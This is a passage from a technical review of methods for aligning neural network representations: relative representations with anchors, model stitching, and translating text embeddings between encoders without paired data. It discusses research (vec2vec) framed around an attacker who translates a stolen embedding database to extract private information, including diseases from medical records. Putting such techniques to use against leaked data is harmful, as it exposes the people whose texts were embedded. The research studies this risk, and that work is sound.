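Anchors can evidently come from a different kind of text than the task. But the test is lenient, because a two-way classifier can succeed even if the similarity lists preserve little beyond the tone of a review. Scores for predicting the exact star rating were 51.7 for Spanish and 37.3 for Japanese. A single multilingual encoder, which needs no anchors, scored 59.6 and 58.0 on the same task, so it is the better choice for the languages it covers.

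### How many anchors, and which ones

Each anchor contributes one number, so with too few anchors, different items can have the same description. If "cat" is the only anchor in the toy case, kitten at (0.96, 0.28) and a word at (0.96, −0.28) both have a similarity of 0.96. Adding "dog" separates them, because its similarity is 0.94 to kitten and 0.60 to the other word. As with the Procrustes formula, the anchors need to span the whole space, which takes at least as many anchors as the space has coordinates.

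The experiments fit this account. With a frozen image encoder, accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors. RexNet, the only image encoder with more coordinates than anchors, produced the worst combinations. A classifier trained on RexNet's similarity lists scored 73% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, when used with RexNet, but only 37% to 44% with the other encoders.

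The choice of anchors made less difference than their number. For word vectors, random anchors did as well as anchors spread as far apart as possible or taken from cluster centres, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec. Anchors chosen from the most frequent words did worse, at 0.84. For images, spreading the anchors out raised the score from 0.27 to 0.37.

### Ignoring other differences between spaces

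Cosine similarity is a good choice only if the spaces differ by a rotation and a rescaling. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *From Bricks to Bridges*, tested this assumption by building the lists with three other measures. One was Euclidean distance, which stays the same under rotations and shifts but changes under rescaling. In the toy case, the distance from kitten to car is 1.6 before and after the shift that changed the cosines, but 4.8 after every vector is tripled. The other two were Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences in each coordinate, and Chebyshev distance, the largest of those differences.

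In experiments on autoencoders trained with different seeds, no similarity measure was always best at producing lists of similarities to the reference points that agreed across runs. The ranking of the measures changed with the architecture and the dataset, and the same was true for pretrained encoders. This contradicts the assumption of Moschella and colleagues that independently trained spaces differ mainly by a transformation that preserves angles.

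Cannistraci and colleagues therefore computed a list with each measure, passed each list through a small trained network, and added up the outputs. They report that the combination scored highest for every number of anchors they tried. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) instead measures distance along the curved surface the data lie on, and one version often beat cosine similarity at connecting pretrained vision models.

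A larger improvement came from a group at the Technical University of Denmark, one of whose members had previously published with Maiorca. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, replaced the cosine with

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the average vector of the space and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Suppose another encoder's vectors are Mx + c, where M is any invertible matrix and c any shift. Subtracting the average removes c, the covariance becomes MΣMᵀ, and the M's cancel. The measure therefore ignores shifts and unequal stretching as well as rotations. (The match is only approximate in practice, because the researchers adjust Σ to keep the calculation stable.) They also replaced single anchors with weighted averages of many paired items,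 using the same weights in every space, which averages out noise.

They compared this with 300 random anchors and cosine similarity. The encoder under test played no part in choosing the weights.

| Test (scores in percent) | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, new measure |
|---|---|---|
| Images from RexNet, classifiers trained on other encoders | 53–57 | 78–79 |
| French reviews, classifiers trained on other languages | 67–69 | 92 |
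| Finding the same sentence in another small language model | 0.3–10 | 82–96 |

The third row is the most damaging for the original method. The method worked tolerably for classification, but its lists from different language models were almost useless for identifying a sentence. The sentences were generated from templates, which probably made them hard to tell apart. Neither change helped much alone. With random anchors, the new measure often gave lower accuracy than cosine similarity.

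However, the comparison favours the new method because that method uses far more pairs. On images, its performance levelled off only at 5,000 to 10,000 paired items. With that many pairs, an obvious alternative is to fit a map directly, but Svendsen and colleagues did not compare their method with a fitted map.

### Fitting the map directly

Relative representations require retraining the decoder, because a decoder trained on ordinary vectors can't use them. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using the anchors to fit a map between the two original spaces. The method pads the shorter vectors with zeros, rescales each coordinate to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and fits one of several kinds of map. The most restricted is the orthogonal map from the Procrustes formula, and the most flexible is an affine map (any linear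 map plus a shift).

With about as many anchors as coordinates, the average accuracies over all combinations of encoders were, in percent:

| Task | No translation needed | Lists of similarities | Procrustes | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 10 classes | 95 | 80 | 93 | 92 |
| Images, 100 classes | 76 | 30 | 71 | 68 |
| Type of question | 87 | 36 | 79 | 82 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | 78 | 16 | 66 | 66 |

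The orthogonal map did about as well as the affine one despite having much less freedom, so after rescaling, these spaces differ mostly by a rotation. Most unpaired methods rely on this condition. Autoencoders trained with different seeds met it less well. For handwritten digits, the average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors was 0.94 with an affine map and 0.90 with an orthogonal one.

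Direct translation's lead over the lists is harder to judge, because the lists scored 36 on question types and 16 on encyclopedia topics in this study, compared with 76 and 80 in the 2022 one. The later study covered more encoders, but their scores differ so much between the two studies that the lists' performance must depend heavily on details of the set-up.

Maiorca and colleagues also translated between text and pictures, using 2,000 news articles and their pictures as anchors. A classifier trained on the pictures did better with translated vectors of the articles' text than with the pictures themselves, presumably because the text contains more information about the topic.

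Lists of similarities to anchors are still convenient when many systems must work together. Ten encoders have 45 pairs, each of which needs its own orthogonal map, whereas one set of anchors serves all ten. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), uses this difference to sort the group's methods into those that project every space into shared coordinates and those that map one space onto another. He argues that known correspondences make both work, because they separate the structure that models share from arbitrary choices of coordinates. The thesis extends the argument to brain scans of different people shown the same stimuli. This account is compatible with unpaired translation but gives little evidence for it, since the shared structure that pairs reveal might be impossible to find without them.

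### Growing 15 pairs into 300

Anyone who can run both encoders on the same texts can make as many anchors as they like. Pairs are scarce when one encoder is unavailable, as with the stolen database that Jha and colleagues consider, or when the encoders take different inputs, such as reviews in two languages. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, reduced the number of known pairs to 15 and had a program find the rest:

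1. The program picks 285 more anchors at random in the first space. Their partners in the second space are unknown, so it fills those places with random vectors.
2. It computes the list of similarities for every item in both spaces, using the current anchors.
3. It matches the two sets of lists with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast way to find a soft matching.
4. It adjusts the 285 uncertain vectors to bring the matched lists closer together, then returns to step 2.
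5. After 250 rounds for words, or 125 for reviews, it replaces each adjusted vector with the nearest real item.

Like self-learning on word vectors, this method alternates between guessing which items match and improving the coordinates. Fifteen pairs determine at most 15 of the 300 directions in a word space, so most of the information must come from the structure of the two spaces, as it does in unpaired translation.

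The first two rows below give mean reciprocal ranks, and the third gives F1 scores for predicting star ratings.

| Test | 15 known pairs | 15 pairs grown to 300 | 300 known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastText to Word2Vec | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Larger to smaller image encoder | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Spanish reviews, classifier trained on English | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For words, the guessed anchors did better than the true ones. The program chose the guessed anchors to make the lists agree on the same 20,000 words used in the test, which helps explain the result. Average cosine similarity was again misleading, as it was nearly the same with 15 known pairs (0.85) as with 300 (0.86).

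The word and image tests were also unusually favourable because both spaces contained the same items in shuffled order, so a perfect one-to-one matching existed. On the reviews, which had no such matching, the extra anchors recovered a little over half of the loss caused by the missing pairs.

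## Joining the layers of two trained networks

Relative representations let a decoder use another encoder's embeddings without training anything new to connect the two. Stitching, an older technique, trains a connecting layer, and researchers have used it mainly to test whether two networks represent their inputs in the same way.

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. To stitch two trained networks, a researcher cuts both at some layer and freezes them, so that their internal settings can no longer change. The first part of one network (the front) then feeds the last part of the other (the back) through a small new joining layer, which is the only part that training can alter. For an input x, the joined network computes

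back(M · front(x) + b)

where the matrix M and the shift b make up the joining layer. The stitching penalty is the joined network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the back. If that network misclassifies 5% of images and the joined network misclassifies 8%, the penalty is 3 points.

Most experiments use image classifiers whose activations are a list of numbers for each position in the picture. The joining layer usually applies the same M and b at every position, so it can recombine the numbers at each position but can't move information between positions. Researchers keep it this simple because a powerful joining layer could learn the task by itself, and the joined network's success would then not be evidence about the front.

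### Which networks can be joined

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the technique. The back of each joined network came from AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and classifies photographs from ImageNet. The fronts came from three other networks, trained on ImageNet, on Places (a collection of pictures of scenes) or on a mixture of the two. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that the joined networks misclassified. AlexNet alone misclassified 43%.

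| Cut after layer | Front trained on ImageNet | Front trained on the mixture | Front trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| 3 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| 4 | 46 | 49 | 54 |
| 5 | 50 | 52 | 65 |

The error was over 99% without a joining layer, as expected if each network has its own coordinates. Adding a joining layer made the first layers interchangeable, even between networks trained on different pictures, while the later layers depended more on the task.

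Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used stitching to test whether all successful networks arrive at roughly the same internal representations. On CIFAR-10, they joined pairs of networks that had the same design but different random starts. They did this for several designs, and accuracy fell by at most 3 points. On ImageNet, they joined the early layers of networks trained on unlabelled photographs to the later layers of a network trained with labels, and accuracy fell by at most 5 points.

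Some joins improved the back network. For example, a front trained on 25,000 images lowered the error of a back trained on 10,000. As a control, Bansal and colleagues tried an untrained front. The penalty was high, especially at late cuts, so the joining layer can't replace a trained front.

In the same year, working independently, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined networks of the same design trained from different random starts, in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They used two classifiers for CIFAR-10 and one that recognises 40 attributes of faces. Even the worst join, after the first layer of one of the CIFAR-10 networks, kept 80% of the back network's accuracy.

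### Training on the task or matching the activations

These results come from joining layers trained on the task, which means that training adjusts M and b until the joined network's final answers are right. The alternative is to match activations directly. The researcher runs the same images through both networks and chooses M and b to minimise

Σᵢ ‖M · front(xᵢ) + b − target(xᵢ)‖²

where target(xᵢ) is the activation that the back's own first layers would have produced. This is a fit to paired data, like the Procrustes problem but without the restriction to rotations. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it did fairly well at many cuts but much worse than task training overall, and that accuracy collapsed at several layers.

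A toy case shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the front outputs a single number, and the back outputs "cat" whenever the number it receives is above zero.

| Image | Front's number x | Back network's own number | Activation-matched, 3.2x − 2.8 | Task-trained, 2x − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0 | −1 | −2.8 | −3 |
| dog | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| kitten | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 9 | 6.8 | 3 |

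The activation-matched layer is the closest possible fit, with a total squared error of 16.8, but it makes the network classify the dog as a cat. This happens because the large value for "cat" pulls the fit upwards and the formula doesn't account for the back's threshold. The task-trained layer has a squared error of 40 but gets all four right. Csiszárik and colleagues saw the same thing in a real network. They started task training from the closest fit, and as the answers improved, the fit to the back's activations got worse.

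Task training has the opposite weakness. The layer 200x − 300 also gets every answer right, but it produces values from −300 to 300, while the back network's own values lie between −1 and 9. Ordinary training on labels pushes toward such extreme values because it rewards confident answers.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the output of task-trained joining layers from the back network's genuine activations, although the joined networks were mostly very accurate. Some joins produced abnormal activations even when a layer was joined to itself, where the joining layer started by copying activations exactly and had nothing to learn.

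They also ran a check on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers. For each layer, they used a measure to find the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself. They then searched a second network trained from a different random start, where the correct match should be the layer at the same depth. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. Guessing would score 12.5% for ResNet-18 and 8.3% for the transformers.

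| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet-18 | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained joining layer, accuracy | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Activation-matched layer, accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Activation-matched layer, closeness of fit | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |

In task-trained stitching, a layer often scored as more similar to some other layer than to itself, so stitching accuracy is a poor measure of similarity. No measure did well at matching layers between transformers. Balogh and Jelasity recommend matching activations, but consider task training suitable for showing that two networks are dissimilar, because failure despite this much freedom is informative. However, a join could also fail because of how it was trained. Csiszárik and colleagues found that joining layers sometimes got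 stuck at poor solutions when they started from random values, but did consistently well when they started from the closest fit.

### Disagreements with similarity scores

Stitching measures functional similarity, which is whether one network can do its task with the other's activations. CKA measures representational similarity by comparing the patterns of similarity within each set of activations. The two methods can give opposite results.

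Bansal and colleagues found that stitching can succeed even when CKA is low. Between a network trained on CIFAR-10 with labels and one that had learned from unlabelled images, CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. One reason is that CKA depends on every coordinate, whether or not later layers use it. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every activation would lower CKA, but a joining layer could discard them. Csiszárik and colleagues trained a joining layer to push CKA below 0.7 without losing accuracy, although successful joins between networks of that type averaged 0.92.

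Conversely, CKA can be high when stitching fails. Shuffling the positions in a picture's activations is an orthogonal map, so it doesn't change CKA. But a joining layer that treats each position separately can't undo the shuffle, so the layers after it would receive scrambled activations. Bansal and colleagues count this in favor of stitching, because the shuffle does make the activations less useful.

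CKA also gives the same score in both directions, while stitching results can depend on the direction. Front layers from wide networks improved narrow networks, but front layers from narrow networks did not improve wide ones. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that a single joining layer can't establish functional similarity and that researchers must test both directions.

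*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) argues that kernel alignment, the family of scores that includes CKA, can be used to bound the error after stitching. The bound is probably informative only when alignment is high, which would make it compatible with the low scores above.

### Successful joins between networks with nothing in common

Bansal and colleagues took low penalties as evidence that the two networks had nearly equivalent representations. *Model Stitching*, a 2022 paper by Hernandez and colleagues, raised the first doubts when it found that layers at very different depths could be joined with high accuracy. It still concluded that stitching is a meaningful comparison, on the grounds that representations with similar uses must in some sense encode similar information.

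Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined networks trained on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In the main dataset, each digit had its own background colour, so a network could identify the digit by either shape or colour. They trained one network on images in which only shape predicted the label and another on images in which only colour did. They then joined the early layers of the colour network to the later layers of the shape network and trained the joining layer on the main dataset. Wherever they cut the networks, the joined network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

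The colour network might still have carried some information about shape that it didn't use, so Smith and colleagues removed the digits from the colour images. They trained a front on plain patches of colour, joined it to a network trained on grey digits, and used only colour patches to train and test the joining layer. The join was 100% accurate.

They then replaced the front with random numbers. For each class, they drew one random vector as a centre and scattered points around it. The table includes this test and two with larger networks. The last column shows the back network's accuracy on its own task, which they used as the standard for success.

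| Front | Back | Earliest cut | Latest cut | Back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Grey digits | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Random clusters | ImageNet photographs | 4.8 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet photographs (10 classes) | Birdsong | 15.4 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Photographs with altered textures | ImageNet photographs | 10.6 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

The birdsong result exceeded the standard only at the last cut, where only the back's final linear classifier remains. A linear joining layer followed by a linear classifier amounts to a new linear classifier, so this join shows little more than that the front had already separated the ten kinds of photograph. The random clusters are stronger evidence because they reached 97% with several layers of the ImageNet network still in place.

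Smith and colleagues attribute these successes to clustering. A good classifier gathers the images of each class into a separate cluster, so the joining layer only has to send each of the front's clusters to one that the back labels correctly. This is easy in a space with many dimensions, since a linear map with a shift can send ten centres to any ten chosen points if the centres span nine dimensions. It doesn't matter what the clusters are based on, but accuracy fell when the researchers increased the scatter of the random points until the clusters overlapped.

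This also explains why the untrained front in Bansal and colleagues' control failed. An untrained network hasn't separated the classes, so the control shows that a joining layer can't create clusters, but not that two sets of clusters are based on the same features.

Smith and colleagues also joined a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that the correct answer for an image of 0 was "1". The joins succeeded, especially at later layers. The joining layer learned the correspondence the labels specified, even though it contradicted the network's original training. Success with the usual labels is therefore not evidence that the front's "0" and the back's "0" correspond independently of those labels.

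### A stricter form of stitching

Researchers who still use stitching to measure similarity have accepted much of this criticism and changed the test. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, agree that high scores for networks that use different cues are misleading. They argue that ordinary stitching ignores the differences between images that the front discards, and they test for these as follows:

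1. For each training image, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until the front's activations are almost the same as for the original image.
2. The back network, run on its own, processes these artificial images.
3. The joining layer learns to reproduce the back network's responses to them.
4. The researchers test the joined network on ordinary images and measure how closely its predictions agree with those of the back network.

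Suppose the front uses only colour and the back uses only shape. An artificial image made from a 7 on a red background may then be a reddish pattern with no 7 in it. Nothing in this pattern would lead the shape network to classify it as a 7, so the joining layer gets no training signal that links red to "7", and the joined network should do badly on ordinary images. If both networks use shape, the artificial image should keep the shape information that both rely on, and the join should work.

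Training the joining layer only on correct labels would defeat the purpose, because the back network's response to the artificial image would not affect the training. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider label training too loose in general and activation matching too strict, since it penalises differences that don't affect later layers. As a compromise, they propose matching the back network's activations at the join and at every later layer except the last.

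They report that the stricter test distinguished networks that rely on different information, which ordinary stitching failed to do. They also found that networks trained to withstand adversarial changes (small alterations designed to cause errors) are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. The evidence so far comes from one type of network, ResNet-18, on small images in ten classes. The test requires access to the inside of the front network, which a company might not grant to an outsider.

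The dispute over whether stitched networks share concepts matters less to engineers, who can combine parts of networks either way, provided the result works. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large pretrained vision models can be stitched reliably with appropriate training.

On a dataset where every digit has its own background colour, a network that relies on colour and a network that relies on shape apply "7" to the same images, so no test on those images can distinguish their concepts. They disagree when a 7 appears on the background colour used for 3. A successful join is evidence that one network's activations can serve the other's task on one set of data. For the networks to mean the same thing by a term, they must also agree on cases where cues such as colour and shape indicate different answers.

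## Translating text embeddings between models without paired texts

The joining layers in the stitching experiments learned from images that both networks had processed. Jha and colleagues consider a harder case, in which an attacker has a stolen database of text embeddings but has neither the texts nor access to the encoder that produced the vectors. The attacker can run a different encoder on any text, and wants to move the stolen vectors into that encoder's space, where existing tools can extract information from them. Jha and colleagues built vec2vec to do this, and describe it as the first method to translate embeddings of whole texts without pairs.

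### Why texts are harder than words

Most common words in one language have a counterpart in another, as with English and Italian, so a program can search for the correct matching. Methods for aligning word embeddings also relied on word frequency, because common words have reliable vectors and usually exist in both languages.

Neither advantage applies to texts. There are unlimited possible sentences, so two collections of a million passages may have none in common, and almost every passage occurs only once. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) compares text embeddings to sparse samples from an "infinite" vocabulary. If only one collection has a passage about the causes of tides, the best available match in the other is a passage on a similar topic, such as the Moon's orbit.

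Matching texts is difficult even when every text has a counterpart. Jha and colleagues gave four optimal transport algorithms the embeddings of the same 8,192 texts from two encoders, and reported the best result for each pair of encoders. When the encoders had different base networks, the mean rank of the right text was between 4,065 and 4,097, which is no better than chance. Three of the algorithms compare vectors from the two spaces directly, which can't work if the coordinates are unrelated. The fourth, Gromov-Wasserstein matching, compares only distances within each space and had worked on vocabularies of up to 20,000 words. It failed here too, perhaps because its search stopped at a poor local optimum.

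### How vec2vec trains a translator

Vec2vec consists of five small networks. Two input adapters, A₁ and A₂, take vectors from the two encoders into a shared space. A backbone T processes the vectors there, and two output adapters, B₁ and B₂, take them back out to either encoder's space. This gives four routes:

```
translate 1 to 2:   F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x)))
translate 2 to 1:   F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y)))
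rebuild 1:          R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x)))
rebuild 2:          R₂(y) = B₂(T(A₂(y)))
```

Every mapping passes through T. If training succeeds, a text has nearly the same representation in the shared space whichever encoder embedded it.

Training minimises four kinds of loss at once:

- **Adversarial loss.** Two discriminators try to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, one in each encoder's space. Two more do the same kind of job on the vectors in the shared space. The translator improves by making them fail.
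- **Reconstruction loss**, ‖R₁(x) − x‖². A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle-consistency loss**, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖². A vector translated into the other encoder's space and back should also come back unchanged.
- **Distance-preservation loss**, (xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))², summed over pairs of vectors in a batch. If two passages have a dot product of 0.8 before translation and 0.5 after it, the pair adds 0.09.

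The last three losses also apply in the opposite direction, starting from the second encoder.

A single loss is not enough to rule out wrong translations. Suppose a translator sends football passages to where chemistry passages belong, and chemistry passages to where football passages belong. If the two groups have similar shapes, the discriminators may not detect the swap. The cycle loss is zero because the swap is reversible, like the flipped maps that fool CycleGAN. But the distance loss is high, because football passages no longer lie near basketball passages. A translator that instead rotates the whole cloud of embeddings by the wrong angle preserves every dot product, so the distance loss is zero. The discriminators can detect this error because the rotated cloud does not coincide with the genuine one.

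The distance loss also pushes the translator toward much simpler functions than its networks can represent. Two sets of vectors with identical dot products differ only by an orthogonal map, so if the loss reached exactly zero, the translator would act as an orthogonal map on the training passages.

### Accuracy on questions and encyclopedia passages

Jha and colleagues tested five text encoders with 768-dimensional outputs. E5, GTE and Stella are built on BERT, GTR on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. The training texts came from Natural Questions, a dataset of user queries with answers from Wikipedia. For each pair of encoders, one embedded a million 64-token passages and the other embedded a different million.

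Top-1 accuracy on new passages, among 8,192 candidates, was between 0.82 and 1.00 in all 20 directions. In six of these directions, both encoders are BERT-based and their vectors already matched without translation. Translating from GTE to E5 made matching slightly worse. Top-1 accuracy was 0.99, but the mean rank rose from 1.00 to 5.19, so the correct matches for the roughly 1% of passages it missed ranked several hundred places down the list on average.

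In the other 14 directions, which are the real test, accuracy was 0.82 from E5 to GTR, 0.84 from GTR to E5, and at least 0.91 in the rest. The worst mean rank was 2.88, compared with about 4,096 for random guessing. Translation to and from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, was much less accurate.

Adversarial training is unstable, so the researchers trained with several random starts for each pair, and these figures come from the best run. Each model took one to seven days to train on a GPU.

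### Sensitivity to components, settings and data

To find out which parts of the method matter, they removed one at a time and trained the GTE-to-GTR translator again.

| Version | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| No distance loss | 0.00 | 4,197 |
| No cycle loss | 0.00 | 3,941 |
| No discriminators in the shared space | 0.00 | 3,897 |
| Neither distance nor cycle loss | 0.00 | 3,365 |
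| No tuning of settings | 0.00 | 4,012 |

The researchers conclude that every component is critical. The collapse without the distance loss fits the football and chemistry example, but it is less clear why the cycle loss should be necessary when the distance loss already rules out most scrambled maps. The zeros may partly reflect bad luck, since the paper reports nine extra models for this experiment and the next one combined, or one per variation. If each variation had only one random start, some might have succeeded with another.

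The last row shows a problem for the attack that motivates the method. The untuned settings did not work, and an attacker has no true pairs for checking whether other settings do.

The second experiment reduced the number of GTE embeddings while keeping a million from GTR. Accuracy was 0.92 with 500,000 embeddings, 0.81 with 100,000 or 50,000, and 0.01 with 10,000. Even at 10,000, the mean rank was 1,462, well ahead of chance, so the translator had learned something about which region a passage belongs to, though it could rarely identify the passage itself. A small company's archive might therefore be too small for this attack, but a large search index would not be.

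### Tweets and medical records

The translators trained on Natural Questions also worked on 800 tweets, despite the slang and emojis. Top-1 accuracy was at least 0.80 in every direction except GTR to E5, where it was 0.53. Medical records were much harder. Of the 14 directions between encoders with different base networks, nine had accuracy between 0.01 and 0.14 among 8,192 records, and the best reached 0.60.

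| Direction | Cosine, Natural Questions | Top-1, Natural Questions | Cosine, medical records | Top-1, medical records | Mean rank, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 23 |
| Stella to GTR | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 18 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 346 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 1,414 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1,030 |

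When vectors were translated from GTR to E5, their average cosine similarity to the true vectors was almost the same on Natural Questions and medical records, but accuracy fell from 0.84 on Natural Questions to 0.01 on the records. Medical records probably resemble one another so closely that an error too small to matter for encyclopedia passages is enough to confuse two patients' records. The E5 results support this. A baseline that matched texts no better than chance still reached an average cosine of 0.93 on the records, compared with 0.83 on Natural Questions, so the vectors for different records must lie closer together.

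Another likely reason is that the training passages contained little clinical language. Those passages determine the learned map well only along the directions in which they vary, and medical records may differ from one another mostly along other directions.

Translation lowered accuracy at identifying the right record in four of the six directions between BERT-based encoders. From E5 to GTE, for example, accuracy was 0.98 without translation and 0.60 with it. The BERT-based encoders presumably embed medical records similarly because they started from the same network, and the translator, trained on other texts, reduced that similarity.

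The translated vectors still had some value, since the right record's mean rank was 346 out of 8,192, or roughly the top 5%. Jha and colleagues could predict some diseases from such vectors, which does not require identifying the individual record.

### Matching clusters in place of a discriminator

Dar, an independent researcher, suspected that a linear map would be enough and that adversarial training was unnecessary. His method, mini-vec2vec, replaces the missing vocabulary with clusters. Two samples of a broad collection may share no passage, but both should contain groups of passages about sport, medicine or films. The method runs as follows:

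1. Subtract the average vector from each set and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Divide each set into 20 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, and take the centre of each cluster.
3. Compute the cosine similarities between the 20 centres within each space, and find the one-to-one matching of centres that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.
4. Describe every text by its cosine similarities to the 20 matched centres. These are relative representations with guessed anchors.
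5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thirty times and join the results, so that each text has a list of 600 numbers.
6. For each text in the first set, find the 50 texts in the second set with the most similar lists and average their vectors. Fit an orthogonal map to these approximate pairs with the Procrustes formula.
7. Apply the map, find the 50 nearest neighbours of each translated vector in the second space, average them, and fit again. Repeat this 50 to 100 times on random samples of 10,000 texts.
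8. Make one last correction using 500 clusters.

Only step 3 involves guessing how the spaces correspond. Suppose the first space has clusters for biology, medicine and football, and the second has three unlabelled clusters, P, Q and R.

| First space | Similarity | Second space | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| biology–medicine | 0.50 | P–Q | 0.45 |
| medicine–football | 0.30 | Q–R | 0.30 |
| biology–football | 0.10 | P–R | 0.15 |

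The program looks for the matching that maximises the sum of the products of corresponding similarities. Matching biology to P, medicine to Q and football to R gives 0.50 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.33. The five other matchings give between 0.21 and 0.30. For a strict one-to-one matching, maximising this sum is the same as minimising the squared differences, so this is the same Gromov-Wasserstein problem, with 20 items instead of thousands.

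The method probably works because it matches only 20 clusters. These still have about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible matchings, but a search that starts from 30 random guesses and keeps the best result takes only seconds. Dar argues that having few items makes the problem easier, as well as faster to solve. Cluster centres are also steadier than the embeddings of single texts, since each averages about 1,300 of them.

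Some of the 30 matchings will be wrong, because k-means gives different clusters each time. Joining the lists dilutes these errors, because correct matchings all favour texts on the same subject, while wrong ones favour unrelated texts in no consistent way. Averaging the 50 neighbours in step 6 helps in a similar way. The average is a reasonable estimate of where a text on that subject should lie, even though none of the 50 is a translation of the original text.

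Mini-vec2vec had higher top-1 accuracy than vec2vec in 11 of the 20 directions, the same in seven and lower in two. Its top-1 accuracy, averaged over three runs, was between 0.96 and 1.00 in every direction, and its mean rank never exceeded 1.10. It reached 0.96 from E5 to GTR and 0.98 from GTR to E5, the two directions where vec2vec did worst. Dar used 60,000 sentences from Natural Questions, keeping 8,192 for testing and dividing the rest equally between the two encoders. Mini-vec2vec therefore had about 26,000 texts per encoder, while vec2vec had 50,000 for one and a million for the other. A run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

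Dar compared his results with vec2vec's published figures and did not retrain it, so the test sets differ slightly. His method also failed on one pair, GTR and GTE, until he raised the number of clusters to 30. Even then it occasionally settled on a worse map from GTR to GTE, with about 90% accuracy, compared with zero where vec2vec failed.

### How well a rotation fits

The success of mini-vec2vec suggests that the flexible networks in vec2vec were unnecessary for these encoders. Once the average vector is out of the way, one rotation takes a text's vector from one space close enough to its counterpart in the other to identify it. (The final map is only approximately a rotation, because each refinement round averages the new rotation with the old map. Averaging two rotations that are 10 degrees apart shrinks vectors by less than half a percent, so this hardly matters once the rounds agree.)

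Translated vectors can be "close enough" without being very close to the true ones. The average cosine similarity between the two was between 0.49 and 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 to 61 degrees. Dar points out that this understates the similarity of the original vectors. The average vector he removes is the same for every text and accounts for 30% to 70% of a typical vector's length, so including it would raise all the cosines. But the remaining part distinguishes one text from another, and the rotation fits that part only moderately well.

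A moderate fit is enough to pick out the right text because random vectors in 768 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Two of them have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, and the closest of 8,191 to a given vector would typically reach only about 0.14. A translated vector with a cosine of 0.5 to its true counterpart is therefore much closer to it than to any of those random vectors. Real embeddings are less evenly spread than random vectors, and those of texts on the same subject are closer still, so the margin shrinks when the candidates are alike. All of Dar's tests used Natural Questions, and it remains unclear whether a rotation would do better than vec2vec on medical records.

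Other evidence suggests that a single rotation misses differences between encoders. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, embedded texts with both a Mistral and an OpenAI encoder, grouped pairs of texts into bands by their distance in the Mistral space, and measured the correlation between the two encoders' distances within each band. In one dataset, the correlation was above 0.8 for close pairs but nearly zero for distant pairs. The encoders placed the same texts close together, at similar relative distances, but differed in how far apart they placed unrelated texts. This matches what Gröger and colleagues found for vision and language models after correcting for chance.

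They also offer a theoretical reason. Contrastive training pulls two versions of the same text together and spreads all the texts apart. Let G be the matrix that describes how much an encoder stretches small differences in each direction around a given text. Up to small terms, training then minimises

c · tr(G) − (λ/2) · log det(G)

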